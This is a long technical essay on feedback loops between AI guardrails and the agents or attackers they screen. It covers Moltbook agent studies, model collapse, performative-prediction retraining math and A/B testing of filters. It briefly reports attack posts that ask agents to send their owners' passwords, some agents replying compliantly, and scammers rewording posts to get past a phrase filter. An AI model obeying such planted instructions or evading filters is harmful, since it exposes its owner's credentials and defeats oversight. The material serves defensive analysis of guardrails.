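A shared feed creates a feedback loop only if reading it changes what agents do. Much of the evidence suggests that Moltbook's agents barely respond to one another. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 88.8% of comments reply directly to a post rather than to another comment, and of the pairs of agents with at least one reply between them, only 4.1% had replies in both directions. Zerhoudi and colleagues put reciprocity at 3.3%, compared with 22–60% on human platforms, and found that 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads.

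Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested influence more directly. They divided each agent's posts into successive groups (of ten, for example) and checked whether each group was closer in meaning to the agent's earlier high-scoring posts than to its low-scoring ones. The shift toward high-scoring posts was no greater than when they shuffled the scores at random. They also compared an agent's posts before and after it commented on someone else's post. The agent's later posts moved no closer to the one it had commented on than to a random post from the same day.

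Posts that ask agents to spread them have also had little success. *Mind Viruses* (2026) filtered 1.4 million Moltbook posts down to about 2,000 that tried to spread an idea. In every cluster of similar posts, one or a few agents had written the vast majority.

These results are good evidence against gradual imitation, but little evidence about whether agents obey malicious instructions. An agent may follow such an instruction once, for example by sending its owner's password to a stranger, and then keep posting about the same subjects as before. Zhang and colleagues found that 4.9% of responses to attack posts were compliant and 7.5% were defensive. These figures don't show how many agents acted on the instructions, because an agent could sound compliant without acting, or act without replying.

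It is also unclear how much of the text agents wrote on their own initiative. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to estimate this, assuming that an agent following its checklist posts at regular intervals and a human intervenes at irregular ones. For each of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by their mean. By this measure, 15.3% of agents were autonomous (a ratio below 0.5), 54.8% were under human influence (above 1.0) and the rest were unclear. None of the six viral phenomena Li examined started with a clearly autonomous agent.

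When Moltbook reset every agent's login after a security breach, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Agents with irregular timing came back first, which supports Li's measure. But on 5 February, during the two weeks Li studied, Moltbook shortened the interval between checks from four hours to 30 minutes. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for four days, then every 30 minutes for four more, would have a ratio of about 1.2 and count as human-influenced. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) estimates from posting patterns and profile disclosures that only 15–20% of active posters have some human steering. Neither study could check its estimate against a record of what owners did.

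10a Labs points out that an attack can do harm whether an agent or a human delivers it. Who delivers it matters more for what happens after the attack. A person who notices that a post has failed can reword it, as the scammers did with the phrase filter, while an agent that ignores feedback may post the same text again, and the guardrail will catch it again.

### Across model generations

In the slowest feedback loop, the output of LLMs becomes training data for later models. Those models can gradually lose quality and variety, which is called model collapse. Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, credits Shumailov and colleagues with demonstrating this decline in models trained repeatedly on their own output.

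Rare cases are the most likely to disappear when an LLM's outputs become training data. Suppose a team trains a guardrail on 1,000 attack prompts, one of which hides its request in an unusual code. The team then has an LLM learn from these prompts and write 1,000 new ones. Even if each new prompt has the correct 1-in-1,000 chance of using the code, there is a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that none of them does. In that case, if the team keeps only the new prompts, the next model has no example of the code to learn from. A test set from the same source lacks the code too, so the guardrail's score stays high even though real attackers can still use the code.

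#### When keeping real data is enough

Small errors can also accumulate. Suppose each generation of models learns an average, such as the typical length of an attack prompt, from n examples with variance σ². If each generation learns only from the output of the one before, every generation adds a fresh sampling error, and after t generations the variance of the total error is

tσ² / n

If developers instead keep all the old data and add n new examples each time, the batch added in generation t makes up only 1/t of the total, and its error counts for correspondingly less. The variance is then

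(σ² / n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²) < 1.65 σ² / n

After 100 generations, the variance is 100 times its starting value in the first case and 1.63 times in the second. Keeping the real data prevents collapse in this example, even though they make up only 1% of what the developers have kept by then.

Keeping all the data is less effective against errors that always go in the same direction. If every model writes prompts that are shorter than its training examples by an amount b, the error after 100 generations is 99b when developers keep only the latest output. When they keep everything, it is about 4b and still growing very slowly. This is consistent with Wang's summary of work by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, that preserving the original data can slow collapse but not always prevent it. A steady supply of new real data does limit the error. If each generation trains on half new real data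 and half output from the previous model, the error never exceeds b.

#### Networks of models that train on one another

Models also train on text from other companies' models. Wang treats this as an epidemic in which models contaminate datasets and datasets contaminate models. In this analogy, contamination persists if the reproduction number R_0 is above 1:

R_0 = √( β_D β_M / [(γ_D + μ_D)(γ_M + μ_M)] )

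The subscripts D and M stand for datasets and models. Each β is a monthly rate of contamination, each γ a rate of cleaning or retraining, and each μ a rate at which old datasets or models go out of use. Wang's main scenario gives R_0 = 2.62. Better filtering of datasets alone would bring R_0 below 1 only if it raised γ_D from about 0.10 to 0.80 a month. Wang calls these rates illustrative, and some are little more than guesses, so the formula is more useful for comparing remedies than for predicting an outcome.

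Wang also ran experiments with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The model's text became more repetitive as the synthetic share of its training data rose. Drawing the synthetic data from several models instead of one helped slightly when all of the training data were synthetic, but made no difference when half were. A guardrail team that buys synthetic attacks from three vendors should therefore not count on that variety to replace real examples.

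Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, let each model have its own real data and its own mix of suppliers. Model i trains on its real data plus synthetic data with weight λ_i, and a share w_ij of the synthetic data comes from model j. The researchers calculate an amplification factor β_i for each model (unrelated to Wang's β), which limits how much of a small disturbance in its synthetic data survives retraining. They prove that models close to an equilibrium return to it if

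ρ(D) < 1, where D_ij = β_i w_ij

Here D is the matrix of links between models, and its spectral radius, ρ(D), measures how much a disturbance can grow per round as it moves through the network. If two models take all their synthetic data from each other, ρ(D) is √(β_1 β_2). When β_1 is 1.5 and β_2 is 0.5, ρ(D) is about 0.87, which is below 1, so the pair is stable even though the first model magnifies disturbances. In general, a small enough synthetic share guarantees stability, but how small depends on which models train on which outputs.

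A network can be stable without being accurate. When the models have different real data, each generally settles at a different point than it would have alone. Wei and colleagues show that exchanging synthetic data makes the models more alike. Their experiments with simple generated data and small images agree with the theory, but they did not test LLMs.

If LLMs converge in the same way, a guardrail will receive more uniform text from the models it screens. A detector that learned from this text what is normal could treat a person with an unusual style as suspicious. The common practice of using one model to check another would also become less reliable, because two models that have learned from each other's output may miss the same attack.

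## Calculating whether retraining settles down

Models that train on one another's output return to equilibrium after a disturbance if each round of training shrinks it. A similar test applies to a safety system whose attackers respond to it. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out the conditions under which repeatedly retraining such a system settles down. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts.

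An invented example shows how the calculation works. An inspector checks a randomly chosen share θ of a network's traffic and stops every attack in that share. More inspection deters attackers, so the attack rate z, the share of all traffic that is attacks, is

z = 0.4 − εθ, or 0 if that is negative

The inspector's loss is

z(1 − θ) + 0.25θ²

The first term is the share of traffic that consists of missed attacks. The second is the cost of inspection, which rises faster as the inspector checks more. After each round, the inspector learns the attack rate, treats it as fixed and picks the θ with the lowest loss. The slope of the loss is −z + 0.5θ, which is zero at θ = 2z, so retraining in this example means setting θ to 2z. The example leaves out selective labels by assuming that the inspector learns the true attack rate even for unchecked traffic, perhaps from reports of damage.

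| Round | Share checked when ε = 0.3 | Share checked when ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 46% | 42% |
| 3 | 52% | 30% |
| 4 | 49% | 44% |
| 12 | 50% | 69% |
| 13 | 50% | 0% |
| 14 | 50% | 80% |
| 15 | 50% | 0% |

With ε = 0.3, the inspector settles at checking 50% of the traffic. With ε = 0.6, the swings grow until the inspector alternates between checking 80% and checking nothing.

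### Why errors shrink or grow

In this example, the distribution map D(θ) gives traffic with an attack rate of 0.4 − εθ. Perdomo and colleagues define the performative risk of a model as its average loss on the data it produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A performatively optimal point has the lowest performative risk. A stable point θ_S has the lowest loss on D(θ_S), so retraining on those data returns the same model.

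Whether retraining reaches a stable point depends on three numbers. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move when the model changes:

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε |θ − θ′|

W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth, W₁ is the least work needed to reshape one into the other, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by the distance it moves. With ε = 0.3, raising inspection from 50% to 60% lowers the attack rate from 25% to 22%. If an attack counts as 1 and a harmless connection as 0, this moves 3% of the traffic a distance of 1, so W₁ is 0.03, which is 0.3 times the 0.1 change in θ.

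The smoothness β is the most the slope of the loss can change per unit of change in the data. The strong convexity μ is the least the slope can rise per unit of increase in θ, so a large μ means the loss curves sharply around its minimum. In the example, the slope is −z + 0.5θ, so β = 1 and μ = 0.5.

Now suppose the inspector deploys θ′ instead of θ. The data differ by at most ε|θ − θ′|, so the slope of the average loss differs by at most εβ|θ − θ′| at any given point. At the choice that was best for the old data, the slope was zero, and on the new data it can be at most that large. Because the slope changes by at least μ per unit, the new best choice is at most εβ|θ − θ′|/μ away. If G(θ) is the model that retraining produces from D(θ), then

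|G(θ) − G(θ′)| ≤ (εβ/μ) |θ − θ′|

Setting θ′ to the stable point, which retraining leaves unchanged, gives

|θ_{t+1} − θ_S| ≤ (εβ/μ) |θ_t − θ_S|

Each round therefore multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/μ. If ε is below μ/β, this factor is below 1, and Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point. In the example, μ/β is 0.5. With ε = 0.3 the factor is 0.6, so the inspector's distance from 50% falls from 10 percentage points to 6, then to 3.6. With ε = 0.6 the factor is 1.2, and the distance grows by a fifth each round.

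These formulas assume unlimited data. For finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues guarantee only that retraining gets close to the stable point, and only if ε is below half the limit.

They also show that if any one of the assumptions is dropped, there are cases in which retraining never settles. Strong convexity can easily fail. If every check cost the same, for example, the inspection cost might be 0.3θ instead of 0.25θ². The best response would then be to check everything when the attack rate is above 0.3 and nothing when it is below. With ε = 0.2, the attack rate is 0.4 without inspection and 0.2 with full inspection, so the inspector would alternate forever between checking everything and checking nothing, even though ε is smaller than before.

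Retraining can settle even when the condition fails, because the condition covers the worst case. For example, if honest users respond to inspection by sending much larger files, the traffic may move a long way in Wasserstein distance. This doesn't affect retraining, because the inspector's choice depends only on the attack rate.

### Why the stable point is not the best one

When the inspector settles at 50% with ε = 0.3, the attack rate is 25% and the loss is 0.1875. Checking 63.6% would bring the loss down to 0.177, the lowest possible. Retraining misses this because it treats the attack rate as fixed and so ignores deterrence. The slope of the performative risk has two parts:

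(−z + 0.5θ) − ε(1 − θ)

Retraining sets the first bracket to zero, leaving only the effect of deterrence. That effect is −0.15 at the stable point, so checking one more percentage point of traffic would lower the loss by about 0.0014. If a manager told the inspector to check 63.6% of traffic, the attack rate would fall to 20.9%. In response, the next retraining would reduce the share checked to 41.8%, and later rounds would bring it back to 50%.

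Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal points are at most 2Lε/μ apart, where L limits how much the loss changes per unit of change in the data. In the example L is 1, so the bound is 1.2. This doesn't help the inspector, because θ ranges from 0 to 1, so no two values of it can be more than 1 apart anyway.

Optimal points are also harder to recognise. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that a team can check whether a model is stable by retraining it on the data it produces and seeing whether the result is the same model. To confirm that a model is optimal, the team would have to know how every other model would perform on the data it would itself produce.

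### When attackers respond strongly

When ε rises from 0.3 to 0.6, attackers are easier to deter and the lowest achievable loss falls from 0.177 to 0.106. But the loss under retraining rises from 0.1875 to an average of 0.28, because the inspector keeps preparing for the previous round. After checking 80% of the traffic, the inspector sees no attacks and expects no loss from checking nothing, so it stops checking. The attackers return, and the loss is 0.4. There is a stable point where the inspector checks 36.4% of the traffic and the loss is 0.149, but retraining moves away from it.

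Smaller steps solve this problem. If the inspector moves only halfway from the current θ to 2z, the rule becomes θ_{t+1} = 0.4 − 0.1θ_t near the stable point, and each round removes nine tenths of the error. This works because the feedback is self-defeating, which makes each full step overshoot. When feedback reinforces itself, as when the items a recommender ranks highly collect more clicks, a full step pushes the model further in the same direction. If a full step multiplies the error by 1.2, a half step still multiplies it by 1.1.

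A penalty on large values works in both cases. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses a model in which outcomes depend partly on a fixed quality, the stable signal, and partly on the deployed prediction. It shows that a penalty of size δ divides the factor by 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty makes retraining settle however strong the feedback is. If the inspector acts as though inspection cost 0.375θ² instead of 0.25θ², the factor falls from 1.2 to 0.8. The inspector then settles at 29.6%, with a true loss of 0.178, which is lower than the loss from swinging but higher than the loss at the original stable point.

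Hardt also shows how to calculate the original stable point from three successive models. The first three shares in the ε = 0.6 column are 40%, 32% and 41.6% before rounding. The first change is −8 points and the second is +9.6, a ratio of −1.2. The stable point is therefore

(0.32 + 1.2 × 0.40) / (1 + 1.2) = 0.364

The inspector could go straight there without waiting for the swings to grow. But the calculation works only if the response is linear and nothing outside changes between rounds, so a team working on a real network would do better to estimate the response with an experiment.

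Hardt is more optimistic about reinforcing feedback than the lamp example suggests. Suppose 90% of a click depends on where the platform displays an item and 10% on its quality. Each round of retraining multiplies the error by 0.9, so after 22 rounds about a tenth of it remains and the ranking increasingly reflects quality. Hardt's result requires every kind of case to keep appearing in the data, and lamp B never recovered because the recommender stopped showing it. Even when this condition is met, retraining may recover only the right order of items, with all the scores too high or too low. This is enough for a ranking, but not for a filter that blocks everything above a fixed score.

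### When the response jumps

Sensitivity assumes that a small change in the model causes a small change in the data. Suppose instead that most attackers leave once the inspector checks half of the traffic, so the attack rate is 40% below that point and 5% at or above it. An inspector who sees a 40% attack rate will check 80% of the traffic, and one who sees 5% will check 10%. No inspection share is stable, so the inspector alternates between checking 80% and 10%, with an average loss of 0.27.

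Farina and Perdomo (2026) say in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that such jumps are common when an institution acts on a cutoff. For example, public schools in Wisconsin give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a threshold, and the students' actual chances jump at that threshold.

In Farina and Perdomo's solution, the team retrains on all past data instead of only the latest round, keeps every model it has deployed, and picks one at random for each case. Farina and Perdomo prove that this mixture becomes stable in the sense that no single model would have done better on the data the mixture produced. The proof requires no assumption about how people respond, only a no-regret learning method, meaning one whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. Randomising also avoids a computational obstacle.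 Anagnostides and colleagues proved in 2026 that when εβ/μ is above 1, finding a single stable model can be as hard as some of the hardest equilibrium problems in game theory, even if responses are smooth.

With this method, the share the inspector checks stays close to 50%, just below it in 57% of rounds and at or above it in the rest. The average loss falls from 0.27 to about 0.19. Always checking exactly 50% would give a loss of 0.0875, because most of the attackers would stay away. The stable mixture can't achieve this loss because it treats the average attack rate as given. Training on all past data is also a disadvantage when outside conditions change, because old rounds slow the model's response to a new kind of attack.

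### When some traffic ignores the system

In reality, some attackers never notice the inspector. In Lee and Zrnic's mixture, they belong to P_t, the part of the data that the model does not influence, which has weight α_t. Only the rest responds to the model, so each round multiplies the distance to the current stable point by at most (1 − α_t)εβ/μ. Retraining keeps closing in on that point if

ε < μ / ((1 − α_min)β)

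where α_min is the smallest exogenous share in any round. Suppose 40% of the traffic comes from sources that ignore the inspector. The limit on ε rises from 0.5 to 0.83, and the factor for ε = 0.6 falls from 1.2 to 0.72. The same attackers who made the inspector swing between 80% and nothing now allow retraining to settle.

However, the stable point now moves whenever P_t changes. If 40% of the unresponsive traffic is attacks, the stable point is 46.5%. If a new tool raises that rate to 60%, the stable point moves to 55.8%, and the inspector has to adjust. The shift is only about 9 points because deterrence partly offsets the new attacks. In a reinforcing loop of the same strength, the same shock would move the stable point by 57 points, the most that Lee and Zrnic's bound allows. A safety team that saw a 57-point move could easily assume that the outside change was much larger than 20 points.

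Lee and Zrnic tested retraining in a simulation based on credit records of 30,000 people. Some simulated borrowers adjusted their features to get better scores, while others, the exogenous group, ignored the model. When the exogenous group's features changed at random every round, retraining performed worse relative to the stable points as that group's share grew. When those features stayed fixed, retraining performed better as the share grew. Data that don't respond to the model therefore help it settle only if they don't change much themselves.

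Real data limit errors across generations of language models in the same way. In Hardt's analysis, which assumes unlimited data, each round of training on 80% synthetic text multiplies the model's distance from the real distribution by 0.8, so about a tenth of the original distance remains after ten rounds.

### When several systems retrain together

A team can pass the test for its own system and still face unstable retraining because other teams' systems affect the same data. Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, call this a decision-dependent game. Travel times, for example, depend on the routes that all navigation apps recommend. If each player's loss depends directly only on its own model and data, joint retraining converges when

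√( Σ_i (ε_i β_i / μ_i)² ) < 1

Here ε_i limits how far player i's data move per unit of change in all the players' models together.

Suppose two inspectors guard different networks against the same attackers, and checks on either network deter attacks on both:

z = 0.4 − 0.3θ₁ − 0.3θ₂

If one inspector never changed θ, the other's factor would be 0.6 and retraining would settle. When both retrain, each ε_i is 0.3 × √2, and the left side of the condition is 1.2. If both start at 40%, they swing the same way as the single inspector with ε = 0.6. Neither team would find the cause by examining only its own model.

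These games have two kinds of equilibrium. At a performatively stable equilibrium, each player's model is the best one for the current data. At a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing its model alone, even after accounting for the effect of that change on the data. In the example, each inspector checks 36.4% at the stable equilibrium, with a loss of 0.149. At the Nash equilibrium, each inspector accounts for its own deterrent effect and checks 50%, and its loss falls to 0.1125.

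A Nash equilibrium can also be worse for everyone than a stable equilibrium. Suppose checks on one network drive attackers to the other, so that z₁ = 0.4 − 0.3θ₁ + 0.3θ₂ and z₂ = 0.4 + 0.3θ₁ − 0.3θ₂. At the stable equilibrium, both inspectors check 80% of their traffic and each has a loss of 0.240. At the Nash equilibrium, each checks more to try to push attackers onto the other. Because both check the same share, 87.5%, the attack rate stays at 40%, and each has a loss of 0.241. Retraining reaches the stable equilibrium only if the inspectors start by checking equal shares. Otherwise they end up taking turns, with one checking all of its traffic while the other checks half.

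Joint retraining can also become chaotic, which means that the models never settle or repeat and a tiny difference at the start can lead to a completely different path. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study learners who predict the same outcome, such as investment funds whose trades move the price they forecast. In their simulation, each model puts a weight p on one feature and 1 − p on another. All the learners start with the same weights and adjust them gradually at a learning rate η. If L is their total influence on the outcome, the rule is equivalent to

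log[p_{t+1} / (1 − p_{t+1})] = log[p_t / (1 − p_t)] − 20η(1 + L)(p_t − 0.7)

The stable point is p = 0.7. Each round multiplies a small deviation from it by 1 − 4.2η(1 + L), so deviations shrink only if η(1 + L) is below about 0.48. With η = 0.05 and L = 14, η(1 + L) is 0.75. Starting from 0.2, the weight moves to 0.998, then 0.838, 0.394, 0.985 and 0.472, and never settles.

Piliouras and Yu prove that, under some technical conditions, the learners converge if their learning rates are small enough relative to their total influence. They also prove that for any fixed learning rate, however small, enough total influence produces chaos in models with two features. Total influence is a sum over learners, so adding learners can destabilise the system even if each one updates cautiously. The proof of chaos assumes that the learners start with identical models, which fits copies of one vendor's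 detector better than a mix of products.

Teams rarely know β, and the number of samples needed to estimate a Wasserstein distance grows exponentially with the number of features. *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps* (Zhong, Liu and Liu, 2025) therefore directly measures how much the slope of each player's loss changes when the players' models change. For the single inspector with ε = 0.3, the slope changes by 0.3 per unit of θ, which is below μ = 0.5, so retraining settles. A team can calculate this from data from past rounds, but the result applies only to the range of models it has already deployed.

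### Where LLM agents break the assumptions

The theory fits applicants for credit fairly well. In Perdomo and colleagues' simulation, applicants change their features in proportion to the model's weights on those features, so a small change in the model changes the features only slightly. LLM agents can respond much more abruptly, as Moltbook's agents appeared to do when its instruction files changed. Agents that share a model may also switch together when a guardrail starts to block a phrase they all use. In such cases ε may be huge or may not exist, and Farina and Perdomo's mixtures are a better guide than the condition ε < μ/β.

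For text, ε also depends on how the team measures the distance between two messages. A measure that counts changed words would treat "send the password" and "never send the password" as similar. The measured change in the data could then be small even when the change matters a great deal for a guardrail.

A guardrail is usually a neural network, whose loss is not convex in its parameters. The loss can have many local minima, so two training runs on the same data may produce different models, and no positive μ holds for the whole loss. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) partly avoids this problem by assuming that the data depend on the network's predictions instead of its parameters. Two networks with different parameters but identical predictions then count as the same model. This assumption suits guardrails because attackers can only respond to what a guardrail does.

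The basic theory also leaves out memory. As Kehrenberg and colleagues note, it assumes the environment responds to each model as if it were the first one deployed. But agents keep memory files, and scammers who have learned a phrase list don't forget it when the platform changes filters. So a platform that went back to its original filter would see different data than it did the first time.

Memory can make retraining more stable. If the inspector's attackers respond to the average of the last two inspection rates, retraining settles even with ε = 0.6, because attackers no longer rush back after one round without inspection. Memory can also make the outcome depend on the order of events. If attackers who leave never return, one round of heavy inspection could make later inspection unnecessary. A distribution map that depends only on the current θ cannot represent this. Farina and Perdomo's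 result extends to data that depend on the whole history of deployed models.

Even when every assumption holds, a stable point can be harmful. Suppose the inspector's employer counts only half of the damage from missed attacks, so that the loss is 0.5z(1 − θ) + 0.25θ². With ε = 0.3, the factor falls from 0.6 to 0.3, so retraining settles faster, and a team that judged the system by how little each retraining changed it would prefer this version. But the inspector now checks only 31% of the traffic, and missed attacks rise from 12.5% of all traffic to 21%.

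Missing labels can have the same effect. The intrusion detector that learned to treat type B attacks as harmless produced no type B labels, so retraining would return the same detector, which is at a stable point even though it misses every type B attack.

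## Measuring the response before and after release

The inspector's calculations started from a known ε. A real team has to measure it, first by testing the system before release against parties that adapt, and then by running two versions side by side. Both tests depend on who can respond to the system and how quickly, so the team should work that out before running either.

### Who can respond, and how fast

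People, organisations and other AI systems adapt at different speeds. Trivedi and colleagues point out that developers can change an AI model in days, while an organisation may need months to change its policies. A first list for the marketplace's phrase filter might look like the one below. The delays are guesses, which the team should replace with figures from its own logs, such as the time between a seller's first blocked listing and first reworded one.

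| Who responds | What they notice | Possible delay | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller agents that download shared instructions | A new instruction file | Under an hour | Samples every few minutes |
| Scammers | Which of their listings disappear | Days | Many rounds of rewriting |
| Honest sellers | Blocked listings and advice from other sellers | Weeks | Honest listings as well as scams |
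| Companies that train seller agents on sales | Falling sales | Months | A group that stays on the old filter |

A two-week test would detect most of the first two responses and almost none of the last. The importers who paste in catalogue text don't need a row in the table, because they don't respond.

### Testing before release against sellers that adapt

To test a new filter, the team could set up 100 seller agents, giving half of them a real product and the other half nothing to ship. A listing counts as a scam if its seller has nothing to ship, whatever the text says. In each round, the sellers post their listings, learn only whether they appeared, as real sellers would, and rewrite them. The team continues until the filter's catch rate has been stable for several rounds. It also runs a second copy of the market with the old filter, because sellers also rewrite for reasons unrelated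 to the new filter, such as to copy the top listing.

The team has to fix the labels for whether each tool answers the question before sellers start writing tool descriptions. In Toolflation, Tang and colleagues ran every tool in advance and graded the outputs by fixed rules, without an LLM. Sellers' descriptions could change which tool a buyer chose, but not whether that tool answered the question. If an LLM had graded the tools by reading their descriptions, an inflated description could have raised a tool's grade while buyers got fewer answers.

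The first round of that market used the vendors' own descriptions, so it worked like a static test. It could not have shown that buyers' success would later collapse under one seller model but not under the other four, because no seller had rewritten anything yet. A static test is still useful for comparing versions, since every version faces identical cases. For example, it can show with little effort that a new filter catches fewer known scams than the old one.

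An adaptive test can prove that a filter fails against certain sellers, but not that it is safe. A team that tested only the four milder seller models would have missed the collapse. Teams should therefore vary the seller models, their instructions and the number of rounds, and treat a pass as evidence only about the sellers they tested.

It also helps to record how the system fails. Tang and colleagues counted a question as lost if some tool could have answered it but the chosen one could not. They then separated questions lost because the chosen tool answers almost nothing from those lost because a capable tool lacked the requested field. A filter team could sort missed scams similarly. Catching scams that use new wording may require a better text model, while catching those that copy an honest listing word for word requires evidence about the product.

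### Whether simulated people respond like real ones

If the sellers will be LLM agents, the team can test with the same models that will respond after release, although their owners' instructions and memory files will differ. If the sellers will be human, the team would have to simulate them. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a team that could simulate the distribution map accurately could retrain for as many rounds as it liked without affecting the real world. So far, LLM simulations of people are not accurate enough for that.

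Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, compared simulated customers with 67 past marketing experiments at a large e-commerce service. The experiments were A/B tests, which randomly assign people to one of two versions and compare the results. For each test, the researchers created 1,000 simulated customers, each based on a real participant, and showed them both versions of the marketing material. The simulation got the direction of the effect right 70% of the time. Always guessing "positive" would have been right 57% of the time, and repeating the real experiment would have reproduced the original direction only 69% of the time. The simulation also leaned towards positive predictions, which inflated its score because most of the real effects were positive. The researchers conclude that the result is not clear evidence that the simulation can predict direction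 at all.

The simulated effects were also far too large. Hut and Masoero corrected for this by comparing simulated and real behaviour from before each experiment, when both groups saw the same material. On 16 of the tests, the correction reduced the squared error by a factor of about 77, but most of the real effects were small, so shrinking every prediction towards zero would also have removed much of the error. A filter team that took ε from an uncorrected simulation might greatly overestimate it and reject a system that would have settled.

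A second problem is that simulated people can change identity between the two versions. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. The LLM may start to play a serious athlete if the coach uses technical language, or someone less active if the coach speaks in general terms. The experiment then compares two different men. LLMs do this because they learned from text in which different kinds of people end up in different situations. By the same logic, a simulated seller who faces a strict filter might start to act like a scammer.

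Lin and colleagues propose checking for this with questions whose answers the test can't affect. A team could ask simulated sellers how many years they have been in business, then compare the share of sellers giving each answer in the two groups. Half the sum of the absolute differences is the distance between the groups. If 30% of sellers in one group claim more than five years and 10% in the other do, the distance is 0.2. Small samples give a positive distance even without drift, so the team needs many runs. Adding details about each simulated person reduced the problem when they were relevant to the experiment, but other details had inconsistent effects and sometimes made it worse.

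Simulated users may improve as researchers base them on better data. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (Łajewska, 2026) builds them from records of real behaviour. It also describes SimGym, which replays real shopping traffic but needs detailed session logs. None of these studies simulated people trying to evade a safety system. For now, simulated users are more useful for finding ways a filter could fail than for estimating ε.

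### Running two versions at once

After release, the team can measure ε directly. Suppose the inspector randomly divides the networks under its protection into two groups, or arms, and checks 50% of the traffic in one and 60% in the other. The attack rates turn out to be 25% and 22%, so the estimate is

ε ≈ (0.25 − 0.22) / (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.3

With 10,000 labelled and independent cases per arm, the 95% interval is

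0.3 ± 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75/10,000 + 0.22 × 0.78/10,000) / 0.1

or roughly 0.18 to 0.42. The whole interval is below 0.5, the limit for this inspector, so retraining should settle.

The 10,000 cases must have labels. If an inspector can label only the traffic they check, the first arm needs 20,000 connections to produce 10,000 labeled cases. If a filter doesn't choose cases at random, both arms also need a random audit that follows the same rules. Otherwise, the version that catches more attacks will appear to face more of them.

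The team also has to choose how different the two versions should be. A small difference exposes users to less risk but makes the response harder to detect. If the inspector checked 50% and 51% instead, it would need about 100 times as many cases for the same precision. A large difference can hide where the response happens. The test covers only the range between the two versions. If most attackers leave once inspection reaches 70%, a test of 50% against 60% will miss that jump, and 0.3 will be far below the true maximum.

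#### Separating the response from outside changes

Running the versions at the same time matters as much as assigning them at random. Suppose the inspector checked 50% everywhere in April, with an attack rate of 25%, and 60% everywhere in May. If a new attack tool added four percentage points in May, the rate would be 26%, and more inspection would appear to have caused more attacks. If the inspector instead ran both versions in May, the attack rate would be 29% in the 50% arm and 26% in the 60% arm. The three-point difference between the arms is the response to inspection, and the four-point rise in the 50% arm since April is the effect of the tool.

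Lee and Zrnic's mixture shows why this works. At any given time, both arms contain the same exogenous part, α_t P_t, which cancels when the team subtracts one distribution from the other:

D_t(0.6) − D_t(0.5) = (1 − α_t) [D(0.6) − D(0.5)]

The test therefore measures (1 − α_t)ε, the sensitivity of the whole traffic. Whether retraining settles depends on this product, so the team doesn't need to estimate α_t separately. If α_t later falls because more attackers start to watch the inspector, the old estimate will be too low.

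The 50% arm may reflect more than outside changes, because attackers may still be adjusting to the current system. If the inspector had introduced 50% inspection only in March, part of the change between April and May could be a late response to the new rate. The outside change may also affect the arms differently. For example, if the new tool works only against lightly inspected networks, the difference between the arms mixes the response to inspection with the effect of the tool.

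### When one arm affects the other

The subtraction also fails if what happens in one arm changes the other. The team wants to know what would happen if it used one version everywhere, but the test has two versions running at once. Here are three ways the inspector could get the wrong answer:

| What attackers do | ε if the inspector changed every network | ε from the test |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to the average inspection rate because they can't tell the arms apart | 0.3 | 0 |
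| Move to the less inspected arm | 0 | 0.6 |
| Complete only half of their response before the test ends | 0.6 | 0.3 |

In the first case, attackers see an average inspection rate of 55%, so both arms have an attack rate of 23.5%. In the second case, the arms have attack rates of 43% and 37%, but the same number of attacks would occur if the inspector treated all networks alike. The third case is probably the most dangerous, because 0.3 looks safe but 0.6 is above the limit.

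Marketplaces have the second problem when sellers compete for the same buyers. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025) measured it on Airbnb, which charged some hosts a higher fee. The researchers grouped listings into clusters. In a random 25% of clusters, they assigned the fee listing by listing. In the other 75%, every listing in a cluster got the same fee. With assignment by listing, the higher fee appeared to reduce bookings by 0.345 per listing. With assignment by cluster, the estimated reduction was 19.76% smaller, because some bookings lost by hosts with the higher fee had gone to hosts without it. The true bias could be larger, because guests can also choose between clusters.

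#### Choosing a remedy

A filter team can do the same by assigning whole regions or product categories to one version. The groups should be drawn so that the people who respond to the filter mostly stay within one group. Only 13.3% of Airbnb hosts searched for specific dates in their own area over a month, which suggests that the bias came from guests comparing listings rather than hosts watching one another. Scammers, however, watch what gets blocked and can post in any region, so grouping by linked accounts or type of scam might separate them better than geography.

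Assigning whole regions to each arm gives less precise results, because cases in the same region tend to be similar. If each region supplies m cases with a correlation of ρ between them, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Suppose the inspector's 10,000 cases per arm come from ten regions with 1,000 cases each, and ρ is 0.01. The variance is then 11 times as large, and the interval for ε widens from 0.18–0.42 to about −0.09 to 0.69. Using four times as many regions would halve the width, but collecting more cases from the same regions would barely reduce it. This trade-off explains why simpler tests remain popular even though, according to *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (2021), their bias can be as large as the effect.

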